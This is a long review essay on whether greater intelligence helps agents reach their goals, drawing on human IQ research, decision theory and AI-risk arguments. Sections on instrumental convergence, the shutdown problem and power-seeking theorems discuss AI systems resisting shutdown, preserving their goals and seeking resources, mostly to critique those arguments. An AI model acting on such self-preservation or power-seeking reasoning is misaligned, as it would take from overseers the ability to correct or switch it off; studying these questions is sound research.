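# Does greater intelligence serve survival, reproduction and helping others?

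## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Being cleverer may not help equally with living a long time, raising children and helping others. A cleverer patient may make fewer mistakes with a complicated treatment. A cleverer student may stay in education until thirty and end up with fewer children, or none, perhaps without minding. A cleverer person who wants to help others may find better ways to do it, but the same skill is just as useful to a swindler.

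The answers matter to a current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers who worry that advanced AI could escape human control start from a general view of intelligent agents, where an agent is anything that has goals and acts on its beliefs to reach them. They hold that intelligence helps an agent reach almost any goal, and that an intelligent agent will therefore protect its own existence and its goals, whatever those goals are. They intend this view to cover intelligent agents in general, including humans, who are the only ones researchers have followed from childhood to death.

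### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls it a stepping stone. Filing a tax return is an example. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that nobody has a drive to do it, but people with very different aims have reason to, because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most of those aims.

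The same thing can be both a final goal, wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, wanted as a means to something else. A woman of seventy may take up swimming to live longer because she likes being alive, or because her disabled son depends on her. An observer could not tell which by watching her swim, and she may not be certain herself. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are, and Häggström considers it debatable whether humans have final goals at all.

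### Three senses of "intelligence"

In the AI literature, "intelligence" usually means instrumental intelligence, which Bostrom describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports a closely related definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, "intelligence helps agents achieve their goals" is true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Bostrom's definition names a set of skills, which leaves open how much those skills help a given agent in a given place.

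Psychologists use "intelligence" differently, to mean something they can measure. Deary (2021), in *Two Cheers for the Cognitive Irregulars*, takes it to be a person's scores on psychometric tests of cognitive functions. Test makers set the average for people of about the same age at 100 and scale the scores so that roughly two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 130 therefore shows how a person compares with other people rather than an absolute quantity, and it doesn't show what the person wants. The whole human range may also be narrow. Bostrom remarks that the gap between the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill looks vast only because we judge it on a human scale, and that the two are very similar when compared with the full range of possible minds.

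The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use "general intelligence" to mean a broader capacity that includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They argue that a human brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. Häggström replies that all the reasoning anyone can point to serves some goal, so the broader capacity is itself instrumental intelligence. This dispute belongs with the evidence on whether intelligence changes what people want.

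Nearly all the human evidence concerns measured intelligence, while the arguments about machines concern instrumental intelligence. Test scores are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for planning skill, because a person can score well on puzzles and still plan their life badly.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's paper contains the standard statement of two theses on which much of the later discussion rests. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This means that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated set of goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

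To explain what he means by intelligence, Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference, and the thesis uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to plan.

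The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how common they are or how easy they would be to build. A finding that more intelligent people tend to be kinder would therefore not refute it, since upbringing, schooling and a shared evolutionary history could link intelligence and kindness in humans without linking them in every possible mind.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about means. Bostrom claims that there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across many different final goals and many kinds of circumstance, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five:

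- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies some way in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, Bostrom's name for keeping one's present final goals unchanged. An agent that stops wanting something will probably stop working for it.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, though Bostrom lists cases in which more intelligence is not worth what it costs.
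- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning what one has into what one wants. Efficiency depends on whose wants are in question. Bostrom notes that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.
- Resource acquisition. People gather far more than they need to stay alive, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence.

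### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on AI often conflate several claims that need different evidence. The usefulness claim is that greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to reach its goals. The stability claim is that intelligent agents will keep their final goals and resist changes to them. The pursuit claim is that intelligent agents will pursue survival and similar instrumental goals whatever their final goals are. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

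The usefulness claim is the easiest to test on people, at least in principle. One could compare people who want the same thing and see whether those with higher intelligence test scores get it more often. If they did no better, or did worse, that would be evidence against the claim for that goal. Some of the existing evidence supports the claim. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review article, cites correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also reports moderate correlations between intelligence and performance at work, somewhat higher in more complex occupations. But school examinations require much the same skills as intelligence tests, so a strong correlation between them is unsurprising. The usefulness claim covers goals of every kind, including some that are nothing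 like an examination, such as a long marriage. Wealthier parents and longer schooling also help people succeed, so a careful comparison has to separate their effects from those of intelligence.

Häggström illustrates the argument for the stability claim with an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. The AI needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Because it has not switched yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. Everitt and colleagues mention an exception, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

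Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the argument itself. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but argue that an agent that drops a goal breaks no rule of instrumental reason, because it never fails to serve the goal while still holding it. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day the wall stays half-painted, but she no longer cares. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper answers that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and passed up something necessary for getting one. That seems right for goals about how the world should turn out, since a half-painted wall falls short of the goal whatever Marian feels on the second day.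 It is less clearly right for someone who aims only to satisfy whatever wishes she has at each moment.

If people foresee changes in their deepest values and take steps to prevent them, and more intelligent people do so more often or more successfully, that would be evidence for stability. People who knowingly choose such a change would be evidence against it. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. He also warns that an apparent change of values may be a change in a person's beliefs about values they already had. And a prospective parent may already have the final goal of becoming someone who loves a child, in which case the old goals led to the new one rather than simply giving way to it. Biographies and surveys will rarely show which of these has happened.

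The pursuit claim is the part of the convergence thesis most open to attack. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence at the word "implying" into a claim about what would help agents reach their goals and a claim about what they will pursue. Money, for example, would help with many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that "pursue" can mean very different things, from hoping to be paid every month to committing armed robbery.

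Thorstad applies the same reasoning to survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The usual argument starts from the premise that, for a wide range of final goals, staying in existence would improve an agent's chances of achieving the goal. It concludes that agents with such goals are likely to try to stay in existence. That follows easily if the agent has one goal. If it has several, survival has to serve them as a whole, and it may conflict with one of them. A father may run back into a burning house for his daughter even though staying alive would serve many of his other goals. So the argument needs a further premise about what else the agent wants, and how much. This gap in the argument is not evidence that intelligent agents will be careless of their lives, because on most days nothing a person values requires dying for it, and they have no competing reason to set against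 staying alive.

### Why people are an imperfect test

Human behaviour is weak evidence for the pursuit claim. As the claim predicts, people look both ways before crossing the road and see doctors, whether their ambition is to breed horses or to write operas. But, in Bostrom's words, "survival is usually part of our final goals", and someone who wants to live for the sake of living will be careful whether or not staying alive also helps them achieve their other goals.

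Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal, roughly, as one that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. "Randomly" here means, among other things, that no outcome is favored in advance, so if the values in any assignment of values to outcomes are swapped around, the result is exactly as probable as the original. Human goals are not random in this sense, because natural selection shaped them to strongly favor outcomes in which the person is alive and uninjured. Bostrom makes the same contrast. One would expect any evolved creature, even an alien, to have motives concerned with food, injury, predators and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them for its own sake.

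Better evidence would come from people who care little about survival for its own sake, or whose concern for it stays fixed while their other reasons to live change. An old man who says he is ready to die, but takes his pills until his wife's care is arranged, is treating his life as a means. So is a scientist who gives up climbing until an experiment is finished. If people like these took no more care than anyone else, that would count against the pursuit claim. Parents of a new baby are a less clean test, because the baby changes what they want as well as giving them a reason to stay alive.

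Bostrom's five goals do not include having children or helping others. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi would have no general reason to want offspring, and Bostrom expects it to cooperate with people only as long as cooperation yields more digits. People sometimes have children for support in old age, or do good to gain a good reputation, but how well either works depends heavily on their society. Here, then, both are mainly examples of final goals that intelligence might or might not advance, and they bear much more on the usefulness claim than on the pursuit claim.

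Reproduction and helping others also need careful definition before they are measured. Wanting children is different from genetic fitness, which is success in passing on genes, including through relatives. A clever woman who wants one child and has one has got what she wanted, even if her less clever sister has four. Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, whatever its motive. If people with higher test scores behaved more prosocially, they might be better at helping, or they might simply want to help more. Only the first would support the usefulness claim.

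## Why more intelligence should help an agent reach its goals

Two farmers have to decide when to cut their hay, which needs several dry days on the ground. One is better at predicting rain, so she should pick better days and lose less hay over the years. This is true whether she wants the hay for her horses, for money or to outdo her neighbour.

Her case contains the three premises of the usefulness claim: better prediction improves an agent's choices, better choices make the agent more likely to succeed, and both hold whatever its goal is.

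The argument also depends on the assumption that more intelligent agents predict better. This is true by definition for instrumental intelligence, but it needs evidence for measured intelligence.

### Do people with higher scores predict better?

The economist Chris Dawson tested this on people's forecasts of their own survival. *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (University of Bath, 2025) describes how people over 50 in England estimated their chances of living to certain ages, and how Dawson compared their estimates with official life tables. People in the lowest 2.5% for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the top 2.5%, after he allowed for differences in health, lifestyle and genetic longevity. People with certain genetic markers linked to intelligence and education also gave more accurate answers. Dawson thinks this suggests that ability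 itself may cause some of the difference, though the same genes could work through longer schooling. People who are comfortable with percentages also have an advantage on this task, so someone who understands her health quite well but answers "fifty-fifty" to everything may still score badly.

An earlier study, *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023), used a survey that asked 36,312 UK adults each year whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same in twelve months. Dawson compared each answer with the actual change in the person's household income, treating anything within 5% as no change. People with the highest cognitive ability were 22% more likely than those with the lowest to be realistic, and 34.8% less likely to be too optimistic. But they were also 53.2% more likely to be too pessimistic, so their lower rate of excessive optimism partly reflected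 more excessive pessimism rather than more realism.

Forecasting was hard for everyone in that survey, and forecasts matched outcomes in about 31% of cases. If people's answers had been unrelated to their later incomes, about 29% would still have matched, given how often each answer and each outcome occurred. Household income is a rough measure of what people mean by being better off, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, intelligence can improve forecasts only to a limited extent when the future depends on other people's decisions and on luck.

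### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between two closed boxes, one containing something worth 10 and the other empty. If it guesses, it is right half the time, so it gains 5 on average. If it studies the boxes first and its accuracy rises to 80%, it gains 8 on average, which is 3 more. Studying therefore leaves the agent better off only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 3. Even certainty would bring only 10, so reasoning about these boxes can't improve on guessing by more than 5.

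The gain also depends on how much the options differ. If the boxes held 10 and 9, the same improvement in accuracy would be worth only 0.3. Similarly, someone choosing between two similar kettles gains almost nothing from becoming a much better judge of kettles.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information: the expected value of the best decision an agent can make with the information, minus the expected value of the best it can make without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under standard assumptions, free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Its central step is an inequality:

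Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

j is an act, k is a possible result of looking, and f(j, k) is the expected value of the act given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result. On the right, it picks one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still choose that same act every time.

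The same holds for the boxes when a clue is right 80% of the time and is equally likely to point left or right. An agent that follows the clue has an expected payoff of 8, with 4 from the cases where the clue points left and 4 from the cases where it points right. An agent that always opens the left box has an expected payoff of 5, with 4 from the first set of cases and 1 from the second.

If one act is best whatever the result, the two sides are equal and the information is worth nothing. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a forerunner of Good's argument in 1931, gave an example. A card lying face down has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). A closer look shows a mark on its back, and 1 in 5 of the marked cards are court cards. Someone offered a bet at even odds should bet against a court card with or without seeing the mark, so spotting it has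 not helped.

Good's theorem is about evidence, but intelligence is partly about what an agent does with the evidence it already has. Good partly addressed this by treating what an agent already knows as a record, and consulting that record as an observation like any other. Working through a problem in one's head could count as consulting the record. But Good's condition was that consulting it takes practically no time or effort, and hard thinking takes both.

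A more serious gap lies between expecting to do better and doing better. Hosiasson had an argument for each. In one, she assumes that the agent's probabilities match how often things happen, and shows that with more information the agent will actually gain at least as much. In the other, she drops that assumption and shows only that the agent will expect to gain at least as much. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs can therefore follow all the rules, expect a profit and still lose money. The usefulness claim is about actual success, so it depends on the kind of accuracy that Dawson measured.

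Philosophers have also found exceptions to the theorem itself. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible accounts of how such agents decide. Someone who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%, and can't narrow it further, has an imprecise belief, as most people do on most subjects. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that "look before you leap" may be bad advice even when looking is free. They would instead advise people to make their actions depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking lets them do that. In everyday cases it usually does. A driver about to cross a desert should check the fuel gauge, because she will fill the tank if it is low.

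### From good choices to success

A good choice can still turn out badly, as when a farmer cuts her hay on the right day and then loses the barn to lightning. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used four long-running studies, with 48,558 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, to compare cognitive ability in youth with later outcomes. Higher ability was associated with better results on most educational, occupational, health and social measures. There was hardly any sign of a level, such as an IQ of 120, above which more ability stopped helping or began to do harm. But ability accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people on some measures and only about 0.2% on others. This fits the claim that intelligence helps people reach their goals if good choices are only one of the things that affect how a life goes, and a minor one for some outcomes.

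Hauser (2010), in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course*, reports that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through education. Perhaps clever people are good at choosing ways to reach their goals, and staying at school is an effective way to earn a good income. Or perhaps schools favour children who do well on tests, and employers then pay for the certificate whether or not its holder makes better decisions. Clever people end up richer either way, but the usefulness claim is that they do so by planning well. If the second explanation is right, much of their advantage comes from schools rewarding test-taking. An equally clever girl in a village without a secondary school would miss most of the benefit.

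### Whatever the goal is

The arithmetic of the boxes is the same whatever they contain, and intelligence likewise helps an agent pursue bad goals as well as good ones. A poisoner, for example, has to plan as carefully as a doctor. Kant makes a similar observation in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he lists understanding, wit and judgement among the talents that become "extremely evil and harmful" in someone whose will is not good.

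The arithmetic depends on there being clues and on the agent being able to act on them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms have survived dangers that "no amount of intelligence could have predicted", and that having many values, rather than one overriding goal, helps them adapt. Planning can still help against such dangers. For example, a family that can't foresee which disaster will strike can keep some savings. But we shouldn't expect protection to keep increasing in step with intelligence.

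Planning helps very little with some goals. A man who wants to sit in the sun on a sunny day needs no strategy, and a man trying to fall asleep will probably do worse if he works at it. Tarsney raises a related difficulty about power, which many writers on AI also regard as useful for almost any goal. He concludes that one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something about its final goals. The same may be true of intelligence, because it is made up of different skills. Someone brilliant at chess and someone brilliant at calming frightened children would do better at different things, and it isn't obvious which of them is better equipped for goals in general. So it is too strong to say that more intelligence helps whatever the goal, but it does seem to help with the large class of goals that depend on choices whose effects an agent can foresee.

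### When more intelligence isn't worth having

Bostrom does not think that an agent always has reason to become more intelligent. For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket for 6 that pays 10 if it rains, and another for 6 that pays 10 if it doesn't. She would pay 12 and get back 10 whatever the weather. Making her beliefs consistent would protect her from this loss, but Bostrom points out that someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or who makes a rule of not betting, loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs and saves herself the effort of fixing them.

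Thinking and learning take time and effort, and memory and processing require resources. In animals, a larger brain also has biological disadvantages. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process complex information and digests part of its own brain.

An agent with reliable expert advice may also need little knowledge of its own. A patient with a good doctor can get well without understanding the drug, but she needs judgement to tell a good doctor from a bad one.

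In other cases an agent wants not to know. Someone reading a detective novel would rather not learn the murderer's name in chapter two. Ignorance can also protect people. A shop assistant who doesn't know the code to the safe can't give it to a robber, and a notice on the door saying so makes a robbery less likely. A man who stops to calculate whether helping a friend is worth his while may damage the friendship even if he decides to help. People also sometimes care about what others know, as when they want to keep a diary private.

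Bostrom says these reasons "often" apply to human beings, which is plausible, but not all of them count against the usefulness claim. The demands of study and the availability of experts are reasons not to acquire more intelligence, but someone who already has it can still use it. The cases of wanted or protective ignorance are stronger objections, because there the knowledge itself gets in the way. Even then, the problem is usually a particular piece of knowledge rather than a general ability. Not knowing the code protects the shop assistant however intelligent she is. Intelligence itself becomes a handicap when other people can see it and are wary of it, as when poker players refuse to play someone they know to be much better than they are.

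### When everyone becomes more intelligent

Much of what people want can go to only some of them. Suppose two equally good candidates apply for one job that is worth 10 to each. Each has a 50% chance of getting it, so each can expect a gain of 5. Training costs 1 and raises a candidate's chance to 80% if the other doesn't train. A candidate who trains alone can then expect a net gain of 7, and the other can expect 2. If both train, each has a 50% chance again, but their expected gain is only 4 after the cost of training. Each does better by training, whatever the other does, but if both train, both are worse off than if neither had.

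Advantages of this kind depend on being ahead. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has nearly unlimited aims and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. More intelligence would be enormously valuable to this agent because it could then shape the future as it prefers. He is more cautious about agents with equally powerful rivals. An agent that starts late might find that the others have already taken all the resources within reach, and he says rivalry complicates an agent's instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands.

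Intelligence test scores are relative, which affects how we should interpret the human evidence. If higher scorers get better jobs, it may be because they do more useful work, or because they beat other applicants to a fixed number of good positions. Comparing individuals within one society can't easily separate these explanations. Both would support the claim that intelligence helps an individual reach their goals, but only the first suggests that a whole population would gain from becoming more intelligent.

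Many gains don't require anyone else to lose. If two farmers get better at predicting rain, both lose less hay. If they sell to the same buyers, though, the extra hay may lower the price, which would pass some of the benefit to the buyers.

### Kant's case for instinct

Kant doubted that reason is much good at keeping people alive and happy. He assumes that nature gives living things only the best instrument for each purpose. If nature's purpose for a creature with reason and a will were its preservation and welfare, which Kant equates with happiness, then reason would be a very bad instrument. Instinct could determine every necessary action more precisely and achieve that purpose more reliably. At most, nature would have let the creature use reason to admire this arrangement, and not to direct its actions with "weak and deceptive guidance". But reason does influence what humans do, so Kant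 concludes that its true purpose must be to produce a will that is good in itself.

The principle at the start of this argument is hard to accept today. Natural selection preserves traits that left more descendants than the alternatives that happened to exist, and such a trait may be clumsy at what it does. So even if reason were a poor guide to survival, it would not follow that reason has a higher purpose. But Kant's factual claim, that instinct would protect life and welfare better than reason does, doesn't depend on the principle. If it is true, adding reason to a well-adapted creature could make it less successful, contrary to the usefulness claim.

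Kant says that the more people devote a cultivated reason to enjoying life, the further they fall short of contentment, and that many of them come to hate reason and envy ordinary people who live closer to instinct. Modern research gives this little support. *Personality and Other Lifelong Influences on Older‐Age Health and Wellbeing* cites earlier studies in which cognitive ability predicts later health and, to a lesser extent, wellbeing, although some of them find only a weak link with wellbeing in old age. In *Associations of intelligence across the life course with optimism and pessimism*, people with higher childhood IQs were less pessimistic in later life, even after the researchers adjusted for social position and number of illnesses. (This is pessimism as a general outlook, not the over-gloomy financial forecasts in Dawson's survey.) But Kant was writing about people who use their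 reason chiefly to pursue enjoyment, and an intelligence test doesn't identify them.

A better reply to Kant is that instinct works well only in surroundings like those that shaped it. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is usually the sea, but on a built-up coast it may be a hotel car park. Thorstad describes a similar failure in a computer program that learned to open chests with keys. During training it developed a goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in an environment full of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. He says such errors become rarer as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of environments, much as they do in humans. An agent that understands what keys are for can notice when it has enough of them. People have settled in deserts and the Arctic by learning to dig wells and sew furs,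 which they had no inherited instinct to do.

This reply shows that reason has an advantage when conditions change, but not that it does better when they stay the same. A reflex, for example, pulls a hand off a hot stove faster than deliberation would. Kant also remarks in passing that reason multiplies some of the needs it then fails to satisfy. An appetite for sugar was probably a good guide when sweet food was scarce, and it is a bad one now largely because people were clever enough to make sweet food cheap. Reason therefore created some of the new environments in which it outdoes instinct, and its successes there consist partly of fixing problems it caused.

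## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

If a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a lorry, her action doesn't show whether she valued her own life for its own sake. She may have, but less than she valued his. Or she may have valued her life only because she had a child to bring up, in which case saving it at his expense would have made no sense.

The two accounts have different implications when a person's other goals no longer depend on their being alive. Suppose an old composer wants only to see his last symphony in print and, perhaps, to be alive. The printed copies arrive, and that night his house catches fire. If he valued his life only as a means, he now has no reason to leave. He has no reason to stay either, so a mild dislike of smoke would be enough to get him out. If he also valued life for its own sake, he has a strong reason to leave. Real people nearly always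 want other things as well, so it is hard to find anyone in the composer's position.

Even an agent with a single modest goal may never finish with it. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make 32 paperclips. It could then check them against the specification, check for mistakes in the checking, and so on. Each check helps less than the last but still helps a little, so the agent continues as long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom uses the example to show how a small goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, but it applies to survival too, since the agent has to exist to run the checks. However, this is a weak reason to survive. If the agent is already 99.99% sure that its paperclips are in order, staying in existence can raise its chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. Almost any other goal, or a small disadvantage to staying in existence, could outweigh that.

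### Omohundro and Bostrom

The argument that nearly all advanced AI systems would have a reason to survive owes much to two papers Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. As Bostrom reports, Omohundro argued that such systems are likely to have several "basic drives", including self-preservation, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks "drive" is the wrong word because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists by willpower, whereas an agent could take great care to survive without fearing death.

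Bostrom's own argument is that an agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it is still around. A woman who plants an oak wood for her great-grandchildren can water the saplings next summer only if she is alive then, so she has a reason to be careful on ladders even if she doesn't care about her life for its own sake.

Bostrom claims only that agents would care about survival in this way "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. The woman's reason would be much weaker if her brother would look after the trees just as well. Bostrom points out that such a substitute might be easy to arrange for software. A program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Humans can't copy themselves, and their children and colleagues rarely share their exact goals,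 so a person's own survival usually matters more to their projects.

Bostrom also expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. If so, more intelligent people with plans for the future should take better care of themselves, but they should also be quicker to see when those plans don't depend on their survival.

### Thorstad's reconstruction

Thorstad sets out the argument, as people use it about machines, in three steps:

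1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would increase its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with such a goal is likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown.

He objects to the move from the first step to the second because goals can conflict, as they do for the father outside the burning house. What the agent does then depends on how much it values each goal.

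Suppose a hospital robot has two goals: delivering the evening medicines on time, which it values at 3, and respecting the nurses' wishes, which it values at 5. A nurse asks it to switch itself off. The medicines have a 90% chance of arriving on time if it stays on, and a 20% chance if it switches off and leaves them to someone else. Staying on would gain it 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on the first goal and lose it 5 on the second, so it switches off. If it valued the nurses' wishes at only 2, it would stay on. The first step is true in both cases, since survival helps with the deliveries, so we can't use it to predict what the robot will do.

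Thorstad's other objection is that the third step is too weak to support the fear of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. People who fear this need to show that machines would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would interfere with many goals. A machine whose goal is to run a good chess league, for example, needs living chess players. Defenders could assume that the machine does not value human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the prospect of catastrophe, but neither assumption follows from the claim that survival is useful.

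Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down can change what an agent wants to do. He compares it with telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog wants to eat it, but once told to drop it, he would rather do that. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its off switch will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on will turn out badly, and it also matters directly to an agent that cares about people's wishes.

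This reply depends on what the agent already wants. A mountaineer determined to reach the summit will turn back if her guide radios that an avalanche is likely, because an avalanche would stop her from getting there. If the guide just says that her husband is worried, she will turn back only if she minds worrying him.

### Counting goals

Another approach is to calculate the share of possible goals for which survival is the best choice. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of four others. Each goal assigns the five outcomes values drawn independently at random from the same continuous distribution, so ties have zero probability. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so staying on is best for 80% of goals, even without assuming that the agent cares about being on.

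Swapping values gives the same answer. If switching off is the best outcome under a goal, swapping its value with that of any one of the other four outcomes produces a goal under which staying on is best. Four swaps are possible, so for every goal that favours switching off, there are four that favour staying on.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of where it goes next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

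Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the right side of the environment contains a copy of the left side plus something more. Turner and colleagues show that going right is then optimal for more reward functions than going left. They say that many environments where someone could shut down or destroy the agent automatically have this structure, because the agent can do so little afterwards. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, most also make it optimal to head for larger sets of possible final states.

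They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

s is the state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which they subtract because the agent is there already and can do nothing about it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the total on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle for good in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random draws.

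These results are about optimal policies. People don't follow such policies, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the results to the policies that real systems learn. The results also require that the agent care about the future. If it cares only about the very next reward, and the rewards to the left and right come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either direction, however many options lie beyond. Because the model assigns rewards to states, it would fit someone who cares about her route as well as her destination only if arriving by different routes counted as different states.

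The simple count also assumes that staying on has no downside. Suppose the values of the five outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on reduces the value the agent gets by 0.3, perhaps because it would have to outwit an engineer. The share of goals for which staying on is best then falls from 80% to about 50%. Having more options still helps, but often not enough to justify resisting shutdown.

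A count of possible goals also doesn't show which goals agents are likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of power depends on the probability assigned to each reward function. If all the probability goes to a function that rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Thorstad criticises a later theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, for assuming that an AI system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. He gives the example of someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes. That person is very unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, although their past behaviour is also consistent with a goal that makes an exception for albino snakes. Upbringing shapes what people want in new situations, and training may do the same for machines.

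### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose final desires are unknown. He represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to each possible world, or complete way things might turn out. He supposes that these numbers are random in three respects. The value we expect Sia to give a world is the same for every world, she is as likely to value a world above that level as below it by any given amount, and knowing how much she values one world doesn't help us predict how much she values another. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected value.

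Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one of them would destroy her. This is compatible with the 80% figure. In the example with five outcomes, she prefers switching off to any given alternative half the time, but it is her top choice less often because she has to prefer it to all four alternatives at once.

Gallow finds that when Sia has several acts to choose from, some are more likely than others to be the best. He proves that, for desires that follow a normal distribution, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average of many random numbers, and such averages tend to lie near the middle. A gamble is therefore less likely than a sure thing to be either the best act or the worst. The effect can be small. In one of his examples with three acts, Sia's chances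 of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias also doesn't clearly favour survival, since keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them in many simple decisions. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she changes them, she ends up in one particular world. If she keeps them, she can pick the better of two. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three. (Whether agents have good reason to keep their goals is a separate dispute, which belongs with the evidence on whether people do.)

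The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards choices that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and she knows what they are, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she waits on the first day 80% of the time. The off switch example uses the same count.

He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. He describes a game in which keeping choices open doesn't favour survival. An agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

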